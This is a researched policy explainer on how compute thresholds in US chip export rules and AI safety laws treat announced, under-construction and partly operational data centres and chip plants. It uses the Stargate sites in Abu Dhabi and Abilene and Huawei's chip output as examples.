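# Whether announced or partly built compute capacity should count toward AI safety or export thresholds

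## What does a compute threshold count, and when does capacity exist?

A compute threshold is a level of computing power ("compute") or chip output at which a rule or policy changes. Governments use these thresholds to decide which AI chip exports need a licence and which AI developers must do extra safety work, and some AI companies have put similar thresholds in their own safety policies. Compute suits this purpose because advanced AI needs a lot of it and because it depends on things outsiders can count, such as chips, buildings and factories. But much of the compute that governments and companies argue about has only been announced, partly built or partly switched on.

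The campus that the United Arab Emirates and the United States are planning near Abu Dhabi could be counted at very different capacities. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), gave 5 gigawatts (5,000 megawatts, or MW) for the whole campus and 1 gigawatt for the data centre on which work was starting. That data centre is Stargate UAE, a project of the Abu Dhabi company G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Five months later, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), G42's builders were working on only 200 MW of it, and the company expected the full gigawatt to take three years.

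It is less certain how much of the 200 MW is running. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres, listed current power as zero in the 18 November 2026 update of its page *OpenAI Stargate UAE* and projected 200 MW for December. The newest detailed satellite image behind that entry was a year old, so the zero reflects a lack of recent evidence more than an observation that the buildings were idle. In late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) still described the first phase's progress as unclear.

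So 5,000, 1,000, 200 and 0 were all defensible answers in November 2026 to the question of how big the site was. Officials had supplied a fifth in June, when they put the first phase at 500 MW, as Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported. Anyone who writes a rule that turns on the site's size has to choose among them, and a few definitions make the choice easier to state:

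- Announced capacity is capacity that its owner says it will build, with no physical work verified.
- Capacity under construction is capacity on which physical work has begun but which produces nothing yet.
- A partly operational site has some buildings, chips or production lines that work and others that do not.
- Demonstrated capacity is capacity for which there is evidence of sustained operation or output. Its opposite is nameplate capacity, which is what a facility would deliver if it were complete and fully used.

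On the public evidence, the Abu Dhabi campus had a nameplate capacity of 5,000 MW, of which 200 MW was under construction, 4,800 MW was announced and none was demonstrated. The 1,000 MW figure marks the boundary of a project phase and doesn't fit any of these categories. People close to a project don't always make these distinctions. In a May 2026 speech covered by Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), the UAE's ambassador in Washington said the 5-gigawatt campus was under construction. Four months later, six people familiar with the matter said the UAE was revising the 5-gigawatt plan because of the Iran war, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

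### Four units that do not convert

The computation that produces an AI model, called a training run, is usually measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A FLOP threshold is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer. The European Union's AI Act, for example, set a threshold of 10^25 operations.

US export controls measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP. National Law Review (2026) defines this as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (in trillions per second), times the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989.5 × 16 gives its rating of roughly 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. It takes 758 H100s to pass 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, but only 334 of the newer B200s or 223 B300s. Analysts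 often divide aggregate TPP by the H100's rating to express it in H100-equivalents.

Getting from speed to a total takes two more numbers, the running time and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice:

FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak × seconds

If H100s run at 40 percent of peak performance, 758 of them would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations. The first 200 MW at Abu Dhabi, which Epoch AI expects to hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, would need about 28 hours and could do more than 300 such runs a year. A FLOP threshold for a single run therefore doesn't limit how many runs a company can do or how much compute it has left to serve the finished model to users.

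Data-centre owners mostly state capacity in megawatts, but the amount of compute each megawatt supports changes with each generation of chips. Epoch AI projects 253,000 H100-equivalents for Stargate UAE's first 200 MW and 2,021,000 for the full 1,000 MW, which is eight times the compute on five times the power. Nvidia claims that its Rubin design delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the preceding Blackwell design, as Epoch AI notes in a report on the Chinese chip designer Huawei. Megawatt figures are also ambiguous, because some cover only the power that reaches the computing equipment and others cover the whole site, including cooling.

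The mismatch matters for US export controls. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs them, advised exporters to apply extra scrutiny to data centres above 10 MW. Its newer threshold, the 12,000,000 TPP given above, equals about 0.6 MW at the computing performance per megawatt that Epoch AI projects for Abu Dhabi's first two buildings.

Chip plants have their own unit, wafer starts: the number of silicon wafers that enter production in a month. Each wafer carries many dies, the pieces of silicon that become chips, and some of them fail. Yield is the share that work. A simple model of the output is:

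working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield, with yield ≈ e^(−defect density × die area)

Yield falls exponentially with die area, so the design of the chip matters as much as the size of the plant. Huawei moved from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in its 910C chip to two of about 400 in its Ascend 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. If a plant had 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a standard 300-millimetre wafer would give about 21 working dies of the larger size or 64 of the smaller. The dies also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor, so a shortage of HBM can keep working dies from becoming finished chips.

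Even H100-equivalents, the closest thing to a standard unit, measure only rated performance and leave out memory, networking and software. The Ascend 950DT has about half the H100's arithmetic speed but comparable memory bandwidth, so how the two compare depends on which of these limits the task. Huawei's weaker software also makes its chips less useful than their specifications suggest. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, failed even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

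### Stock and flow

Rules have limited both the stock of installed chips and the flow of chips made, bought or shipped per year. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS later announced it would not enforce, limited a flow. It let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s, so a customer who took the full allowance for two years would have held 53,800,000 TPP without exceeding the limit. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold applies to a stock, the computing power that a data centre makes available to certain customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the threshold also adds up "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, so splitting chips among linked buildings does not avoid it.

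One year's chip production can also overstate a company's ongoing capacity if it draws on stockpiled parts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 will use slower memory that Huawei could buy in China, and about 430,000 will depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in during 2025. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out within the year, so the 1.5 million figure does not show how many chips Huawei can make every year.

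### How a data centre comes into being

A data centre passes through roughly seven stages, and each leaves different traces.

| Stage | Evidence it leaves | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Press releases, statements to investors | Whether the owner has money, land or power |
| Land and permits | Title records, planning files, air permits for generators | Whether building will start |
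| Power contract | Utility filings, financing of power plants | When the power will arrive, and how much |
| Construction | Satellite images, contractors' reports | What is inside the buildings |
| Power connected | Utility statements, visible substations or turbines | How much the site draws |
| Chips installed | Export licences, shipping and supplier records | Whether the chips have power |
| Sustained use | Metered electricity, heat from cooling equipment, customers' workloads | What the chips compute, and for whom |

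Early traces are easy to produce. Projects waiting for a grid connection in the United States total about 2,300 gigawatts, according to The National. By comparison, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that all seven US sites of Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, will total a little over 9 gigawatts by 2029. A place in the grid queue is weak evidence that anything will run. A signed power project is stronger evidence, but its headline capacity can exceed the power it supplies continuously. One scheme in the UAE, for example, combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with batteries to supply 1 gigawatt around the clock.

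Construction is harder to fake than an announcement. Satellite images showed land clearing at Stargate UAE in June 2025 and two partly built halls that November, with no clear sign of work on others. In February 2026 the contractor ALEC told the Dubai stock exchange that the structures for the first 200 MW were up and that mechanical and electrical work was well under way (Zawya, *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*). A listed company has more to lose from a false statement to its exchange than from an optimistic press release. In August an executive of Khazna, the G42 company building the site, described two enclosed 100 MW buildings with equipment on the roofs and installation going on inside. He said the project also needed power generation, transmission and distribution to the site, which Khazna does not build alone (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI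 Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026).

The stages do not always follow the order in the table. The first AI chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, before the first buildings were online. SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis began operating in January 2026 but joined the public grid only towards the end of the year (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). The company had gas turbines in the meantime. A rule based on grid connection would have counted no capacity there for most of a year while chips were running.

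Colossus 2 also shows why the last two rows of the table should be separate. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, says the company's Memphis-area cluster has more than 1 gigawatt of computing equipment. Skidmore found it unclear how much of that equipment is running and how much is installed but has no power. Musk also said the new grid connection was almost a gigawatt, but the utility did not confirm that number or how much power was available at once.

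Partly operational sites are common, so the word "operational" on its own is not much use in a rule. In April 2026, Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, was already running at an estimated 0.6 gigawatts, while the six other US sites were under construction. That was less than 7 percent of the projected power for Stargate in the United States, but it was all at one very large data centre. For a regulator who wants to know what someone could train this month, the capacity working at each site is more useful than the percentage for the whole programme.

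### How a chip plant comes into being

The early stages of building a chip plant are easy to see but are weaker evidence of capacity than the later ones. An announcement produces a press release and perhaps an application for subsidies. Satellite images show the shell of the building, but the machines inside account for most of an advanced plant's cost and make the chips. Installing them generates customs records and sales in the toolmakers' accounts. Engineers then run trial wafers to find faults and raise the yield, which leaves few public traces beyond samples in customers' hands. A product is qualified once a customer has tested it and accepted it for use. Volume output begins only after that, and it provides the best evidence because outsiders can buy products containing the chips and take them apart.

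Even a finished chip may be misleading evidence of a country's manufacturing capacity. Epoch AI recounts that a teardown of Huawei's 910C found processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from the Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Sales of the 910C showed that Huawei could assemble and sell the chip, but they were poor evidence of what Chinese plants could make.

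Capacity estimates also depend on the dates used. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month in 2026. Epoch AI treats the second figure as the December rate and assumes that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. Multiplying the December rate by twelve gives 360,000 wafers for the year. But if the rate rises steadily, CXMT will start only about 210,000 wafers in 2026, and at most about 111,000 will have been started early enough to become finished chips by December. None of these totals accounts for yield losses.

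### Tightening and loosening

Tightening thresholds add restrictions or duties when someone crosses them. One is the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre "is providing or will provide" more than that amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The words "will provide" mean that planned capacity counts. For example, a data centre might rent 400 H100s to a Chinese company and agree to add 600. The running chips total 6.3 million TPP, about half the threshold, but the planned total is 15.8 million, so an exporter that knows of the agreement needs a licence before shipping the 600 chips. If only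 running chips counted, a single large shipment could take the data centre past the threshold before anyone had to apply.

A loosening threshold removes restrictions once it is crossed. In export control, the usual argument for such a threshold is foreign availability, meaning that a restriction fails if buyers can get a comparable item elsewhere. Under a hypothetical rule, the United States would relax its limits on chip sales to China once Huawei could make 1.2 million AI chips a year. Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 1.5 million would meet that threshold, but the estimate falls to 990,000 without the chips that depend on stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If the rule counted expansion plans, CXMT's expected increase to 100,000 HBM wafers a month in 2028 could be enough to relax the limits two years before the memory existed.

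Counting planned capacity therefore imposes restrictions earlier under the first kind of threshold and lifts them earlier under the second. If the forecast is wrong and the 600 chips never arrive, the exporter has applied for a licence it did not need. The United States has a harder mistake to undo if the memory plant never reaches its planned capacity, because it has sold advanced chips in response to competition that did not appear and cannot easily get them back.

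## Do existing laws count capacity that is not yet running?

Some do. US officials count chips already shipped when deciding how many AI chips may go to China, but they also count computing power that a foreign data centre has yet to provide when deciding whether it needs a licence. The main AI safety laws in Europe and the US states count the compute a developer intends to use for a training run, not the capacity it owns or has announced. Under current rules, an announcement matters only as evidence of what someone knows or intends.

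### Chips for China

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP with less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists at 20,919 TPP, just under the limit. BIS justified the change as a way to secure the benefits of US leadership in AI. Applicants must supply nine certifications to get the new review, and BIS can still refuse the licence.

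One of the nine contains a cap. For each product, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may be no more than half the total TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States. BIS also fixed the period for the US total, which runs from the product's first commercial shipment "to the time of the license application":

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped for US use by the application date

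Suppose a company has shipped 600,000 H200s to US customers when it applies, and has orders from them for another 200,000. Under the 50 percent ratio, it can export up to 300,000 to China. If orders counted, the limit would be 400,000. But if US customers then cancelled half of those orders, US shipments would stop at 700,000, and China could have received 50,000 more chips than the ratio allows. The actual rule requires the company to ship the extra chips in the United States before it can cite them in a new application.

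A shipped chip counts toward the cap even if the US customer doesn't yet have the power to run it, which may be true of some of the equipment at Colossus 2. The formula also doesn't subtract chips that have failed or that customers have retired. The cap therefore measures deliveries, which happen late in a data-centre project but before any capacity has been demonstrated.

The cap is also a rough way to achieve BIS's stated aim of keeping the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding US capabilities or supply. It compares shipments of a single product, with separate allowances for the H200 and the MI325X, and leaves out the chips that China makes for itself. As US customers move to newer chips, the allowance for an older one stops growing, whatever happens to total US capacity.

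In another certification, the applicant must show that exports to China will not delay "any existing or new orders" from US customers for any of its advanced chips. Because new orders count, a licensed exporter might have to hold back a shipment to China if a US customer placed a large order after BIS approved the sale. Future US demand cannot, however, raise the cap.

The applicant must also certify that the Chinese order will not use capacity at foundries, the plants that make chips to other companies' designs, that would otherwise have made similar or better chips for US users. That requires a judgement about what the foundry would have produced without the order. If the foundry plans to open a new production line next year, the exporter could argue that there will be enough capacity for both the Chinese order and US users. The regulation does not settle whether a planned line counts.

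The cap is easier to check than these promises because BIS can compare a company's shipping records with its customers' records. An independent US laboratory must test the chips before export and may test only a sample, but the test only confirms their technical specifications. For supply and foundry capacity, BIS starts with the applicant's own data and can use any method it "deems appropriate" to confirm them.

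The rule's summary also includes a condition that the chip must have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. That would exclude any chip still in development in January 2026, regardless of its performance. The condition is not among the nine certifications, so its legal weight is uncertain.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in other countries. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from avoiding the existing restrictions this way when it announced the remote-access rule in November 2026. The rule's 12,000,000 TPP threshold covers the computing power that a foreign data centre "is providing or will provide" to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau, China, Russia, Iran or one of 19 other countries under a US arms embargo ("covered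 companies" below).

A site of less than 1 MW that serves only a Chinese company can be above the threshold, while a 1-gigawatt data centre with no such customers is below it. Total processing performance (TPP) is a measure of peak speed, so a customer's chips count the same whether they sit idle or run all day. The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, as National Law Review notes, because their chips have not left the country.

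Take a data centre in Japan with three of Nvidia's GB300 racks, all of which serve one Chinese company. Each rack holds 72 chips and has a rating of about 3,888,000 TPP, so the three come to 11,664,000, just below the threshold. With a fourth they would come to 15,552,000. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on what it knows about the order:

- If the fourth rack is for the Chinese company, the exporter needs a licence before shipping it, even though the data centre is still below the threshold on that day.
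- If the fourth rack is for a Japanese company, the Chinese company's access stays at 11,664,000 TPP and this control does not require a licence.
- If the exporter knew from the start that the Chinese company would get four racks, then on a literal reading it needed a licence for the first one.
- If four racks already serve the Chinese company and a fifth is for a Japanese one, the fifth seems to need a licence too, because the test is which data centre the chips are going to.

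The last case gives data-centre owners a reason to keep covered customers in separate facilities. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider doing so.

It is less clear whether separate customers' shares add up. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the total compute that covered companies receive at a data centre. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to compute provided to "a Restricted Country-headquartered company", in the singular. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent two racks, the first reading gives a combined total of 15,552,000 TPP and the second gives 7,776,000 TPP for each company.

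A plan counts only if the exporter has "knowledge" of it at the time of the transaction. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and the general definition in US export regulations extends this to an event's "future occurrence". A signed contract for the fourth rack would normally be enough, but a brochure that advertises space for 100 racks without naming any customers probably would not be. An option to rent a fourth rack at a fixed price is less clear, and BIS has not put a percentage on "high probability". The phrase "will provide" also has no time limit, so a plan for 2029 could count if the exporter thought it likely enough.

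BIS expects an exporter to collect information on how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns them. The screening also has to look for customers that train or supply AI models for covered companies. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. A data centre under construction may have few customers to screen, so the exporter would have to rely on contracts and sales plans, and BIS could later dispute what these showed.

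**Linked data centres.** A digital connection is enough for BIS to add sites together if they operate "as a unified whole". Two sites that each held two GB300 racks for the same Chinese company would exceed the threshold if linked, but each would be well below it if not. The rule covers access that the sites "will provide", so an exporter that knew the operator planned to link them after the chips arrived would be taking a risk by treating them as separate.

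BIS also regulates changes of use after export, so it does not depend entirely on the exporter's forecast. Suppose the data centre in Japan bought its fourth rack for a Japanese customer, as in the second case above, and a year later gives it to the Chinese company. BIS treats this change as a transfer that needs authorisation, even though no chip has moved. According to WilmerHale, the rule applies to whoever possesses the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. National Law Review notes that exporters who ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this duty. A mistaken forecast therefore does less harm, provided that BIS finds out about the change.

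**Existing services.** The transition clause is narrower, because it covers only services that were already running. A data centre that provided "significant" compute to covered companies before the rule's publication must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not define "significant", though it appears to mean the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. If so, a data centre with four GB300 racks in service for a Chinese company on 18 November needs a licence to continue. One with three in service and a fourth on order can continue without one, but its supplier needs a licence to deliver the fourth.

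Some arrangements are hard to classify, such as a contract signed in October for a service that starts in January, or a data centre that was partway through adding racks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule leaves open important questions about who gets the 90 days. Qualifying shipments already on the way on 19 November can proceed under the old rules if they finish within 30 days, but this does not apply to chips that a customer had ordered but that were still in a warehouse.

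**The 50 percent test.** BIS also says that a control dating from 2023 already covered some remote access. On its reading, exporters needed a licence when a covered company was the data centre's "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user". Counting unfinished capacity has the opposite effect here, because it can take a site outside the control. Suppose a data centre has two racks running, both rented to a Chinese company, and eight more planned for other customers. The Chinese company uses 100 percent of the running compute but only 20 percent of the planned total. If planned racks counted, the control would not apply, even though the Chinese company was the site's only current customer. The phrase "total compute" doesn't make clear whether planned racks count, so the safer reading for an exporter is to count only what is running.

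BIS claims that this reading applied all along and says that companies in violation should disclose the violation voluntarily, but Morrison Foerster call its assertions about past deployments contestable. Less than six months earlier, in guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) had told genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the regulations that they did not have to stop their existing activities.

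The November rule also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The requirement has no compute threshold, so it applies regardless of the data centre's size or how much of it is finished. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports that list the products, quantities, TPP and transaction dates. The reports should give BIS a good record of chips delivered to those recipients, but they will not show how many of the chips have power.

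The rule is binding now, but it could change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the legal authority for all of the rule. BIS had previously advised that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A legal challenge would probably be more likely to succeed against the duties on operators whose chips are already abroad than against the licence requirement for new exports, because BIS has traditionally regulated hardware exports.

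### What the AI Diffusion Rule counted

BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* confirms that the November rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The older rule is still relevant because it distinguished planned capacity from actual chips more clearly than its replacement does.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into three groups. The United States and close allies had almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, and arms-embargoed countries had none. The countries in between, including India, Poland and the UAE, each had a cumulative national cap on TPP, which for most of them was 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a company from one of these countries that won a special approved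 status could receive more than six times its country's whole allowance. The firm warned companies without that status that they were in a race with other importers for the national quota. Under such a cap, announcing a data centre would not have reserved any chips for it, and buyers had an incentive to order early.

Large cloud companies from the United States and allied countries could apply for a different status, universal validated end user, which let them build data centres in many countries without a separate licence each time. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, they had to give BIS 60 days' notice of any planned construction or installation of a data centre in a country they had not previously reported. They also had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, but BIS measured this by the TPP of the chips that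 they and their affiliates owned.

Chips on order therefore didn't help a company meet the 75 percent requirement. A company that owned the equivalent of 1,000,000 H100s could place 250,000 of them in other countries. If BIS had also counted 400,000 on order for US sites, the company could have placed 350,000 abroad before any of the 400,000 existed. Counting US orders would likewise increase what a company could sell to China under the January 2026 cap, so the cautious choice in both cases was to leave planned capacity out.

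BIS also tracked smaller deliveries. According to JD Supra, the rule attached notification duties to each customer's annual licence-free allowance. An exporter had to tell BIS before sending a shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, equivalent to about 200 H100s, and the customer had to report when it had used up its allowance. The exporter's duty applied only once there was a specific shipment to report.

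The caps depended partly on the date. BIS said in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that a three-year roadmap would make the policy predictable, but it declined to set allocations for later years because security needs and the industry were changing. Companies had 120 days from publication to comply. Shortly before that period ended, in May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so there is no record of how well the caps would have worked.

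### AI safety laws count training runs

The main AI safety laws apply to developers and their models, so a company could own a million idle chips without crossing any of the laws' compute thresholds. Planned compute counts only when it is for a particular model, and the laws differ on when it starts to count.

The European Union's AI Act has the earliest trigger of those in force. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" when the compute used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOPs. The presumption classes the model as one with "systemic risk", so its developer must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". A planned training run can therefore trigger the duty to notify,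 although the presumption applies only once the compute has been used.

Suppose a developer reserves 10,000 H100s for a 60-day training run and expects them to run at 40 percent of peak performance. The run will pass 10^25 FLOPs on the thirtieth day. If the law counted only completed compute, the notification would be due around day 44. Because the developer can do this calculation before training starts, the two-week notification period begins as soon as it settles on the plan. The Act's preamble gives the same reason, that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance.

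Plans that depend on an unfinished data centre are harder to classify. A developer that plans to train its next model at a site due to open in a year may not know whether the site will open on time or how many chips it will have. It could reasonably say that it doesn't yet "know" that the model will pass the threshold. The US export standard requires only awareness of a high probability, so it would cover more of these cases. Still, a needless notification in Europe does the developer little harm, since it can tell the Commission that its plans have changed.

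California law counts planned compute once training starts. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "frontier developer" is someone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" such a model and who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute. Because the definition includes intended compute, a company training its first model of this size becomes a frontier developer on the first day of the run, rather than when it passes 10^26 operations, perhaps near the end.

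A start-up that orders 200,000 chips and tells investors it will build a frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer until it starts training one. Even then, the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A new frontier developer with a very large cluster but little revenue would have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about its model at release and reporting critical safety incidents.

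New York reached a similar position through amendment. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, defined a large developer as one that had already trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for training such models. This would have left out a well-funded newcomer in the middle of its first large run, although drafts of the bill had a separate duty for people who set out to train a model that would qualify them as large developers. Amendments in 2026 replaced these definitions with ones modelled on California's, including the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test. Intended compute should therefore count in New York once training has begun. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

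The US federal government went further in 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on both models and computing clusters. Companies that were developing powerful models, or had shown an intent to do so, had to report "ongoing or planned activities" related to training them. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The interim threshold for a cluster was a *theoretical maximum* of 10^20 operations a second, or about 101,000 H100s at their rated speed. This is 133 times the threshold in the November 2026 export rule.

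In September 2024, BIS proposed a regulation to make this reporting routine. Companies and individuals would have had to notify BIS each quarter if they had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquired or developed a cluster above the 10^20 threshold, or planned to do either within six months. The six-month limit would have defined how far ahead a company had to look, which "will provide" in the export rule does not. A company would not have had to report a cluster that it hoped to build in three years. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final regulation.

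Counting plans would have had relatively minor consequences under the proposal because companies only had to file a report. If a planned cluster never appeared, the government would have had a wrong entry in its records, and the company would have lost some staff time. Requiring an export licence has larger consequences for both sides, because the exporter cannot ship while it waits for an answer and BIS may refuse.

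| Rule | What it measures | How it treats plans | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS rule on H200-class chips | TPP exported to China and Macau, as a share of TPP shipped for US use | US orders do not raise the cap; applicants must certify that US customers will not face delays or lose foundry capacity | In force since 15 January 2026 |
| BIS remote-access rule | Aggregate TPP that covered companies can use at one data centre or linked ones | Planned access counts if the exporter has "knowledge" of it | In force since 19 November 2026; comments open until 19 January 2027 |
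| AI Diffusion Rule | TPP by customer, country or company | Some companies had to report planned data centres; only chips they owned counted toward their geographic limit | BIS announced non-enforcement in May 2025 and rescinded most of it in November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | FLOPs used to train a model | Developers must notify the Commission once they know a model will pass 10^25 | In force; duties for these models began in August 2025 |
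| California SB 53 | Operations used to train a model, plus the developer's revenue | Intended compute counts once training has begun | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Operations used to train a model, plus the developer's revenue | Modelled on California's approach | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Training operations; a cluster's theoretical maximum speed | Companies had to report planned training and clusters in development | Revoked in January 2025 |
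| BIS reporting proposal of 2024 | Training operations; a cluster's theoretical maximum speed | Companies would have reported plans for the next six months | Not final when the executive order behind it ended |

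## How much announced capacity gets built, and how late?

Anyone who counts announced capacity toward a threshold is making a forecast, and so is an exporter that has to judge whether a data centre "will provide" a certain amount of compute. It would help to know what share of announced data centres or chip plants are working by the promised date, but there doesn't seem to be a reliable figure for either. The available evidence consists of some well-documented projects, records from electricity grids, and a study of chip plant construction times that excludes plants that were never finished.

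A single completion rate would also not show whether the owner built the capacity late, built less of it or never built it. A plant that opens two years late adds nothing to next year's total but may count in full toward a total for 2030, whereas a cancelled plant adds to neither.

### Abilene and Abu Dhabi

Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings. Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI uses them, and the developer Crusoe builds the site. The announced size of 1.2 gigawatts includes cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* counts only the power for computing equipment in its timeline, which is 824 megawatts for the same eight buildings.

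| Date | MW running | Share of 824 MW | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 103 | 12.5% | Satellite images and company statements |
| 24 December 2025 | 206 | 25% | A regulatory filing and satellite images |
| 23 May 2026 | 412 | 50% | Epoch AI's estimate, a month after Oracle reported 200 MW |
| 10 September 2026 | 618 | 75% | Oracle's statement to investors that it had delivered six buildings |
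| 1 November 2026 | 824 | 100% | Extrapolation from earlier buildings, with no confirmation |

The first two buildings at Abilene were built quickly but still ran behind schedule. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* dates the start of their vertical construction to September 2024. Crusoe announced 12 months later that they were operational, the shortest time Cleanview has measured. But Crusoe had said in March 2025 that it expected to connect power to them in the first half of that year, and Epoch AI thinks the second building was not fully running until late December.

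The other six buildings also took longer than planned. In March 2026 they were due by the middle of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026). By Epoch AI's dates, only a third of that capacity was running at the end of June, and two thirds by 10 September. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, but if Epoch AI's extrapolation is right, they were about four months late, which is still quick for a project this size.

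Outsiders have overestimated the site's progress too. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 0.6 gigawatts was running there, including cooling. Oracle then posted that 0.2 gigawatts was operational, and on 22 April Epoch AI lowered its estimate to about 0.3 gigawatts, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The corrected figure is about 3 percent of the power Epoch AI projects for Stargate's US sites, down from nearly 7 percent. Epoch AI also moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November.

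OpenAI and Oracle dropped a separate plan to add about 600 MW at Abilene. Tom's Hardware describes failed financing talks and a report that power for the expansion was about a year away. By then Nvidia would be selling a newer generation of chips. The companies had never finalised the lease, so this was announced capacity at most. Cleanview reports that Crusoe later signed up Microsoft to take the capacity. The expansion therefore counts as "never built" for OpenAI, but the same megawatts may still count toward US compute.

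Even after capacity is running, it can go offline. Cleanview reports that problems with power and cooling equipment took Abilene offline for days at a time during its first winter. Abilene's progress is also a poor guide to the other Stargate sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* reports that a second site about 20 kilometres away, with a projected 1,400 MW, had no computing equipment online in July 2026. That site was still under construction, so it would be wrong to count this as a failure.

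The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi is due by the end of 2026. The builder, Khazna, told Khaleej Times in August that it was on track to hand over capacity to customers this year. Epoch AI's December estimate relies partly on a comparison with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which is more than a year late. In November 2025, the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind Ajman's but were progressing faster. Epoch AI has no newer images, so it can't tell whether they kept up that pace.

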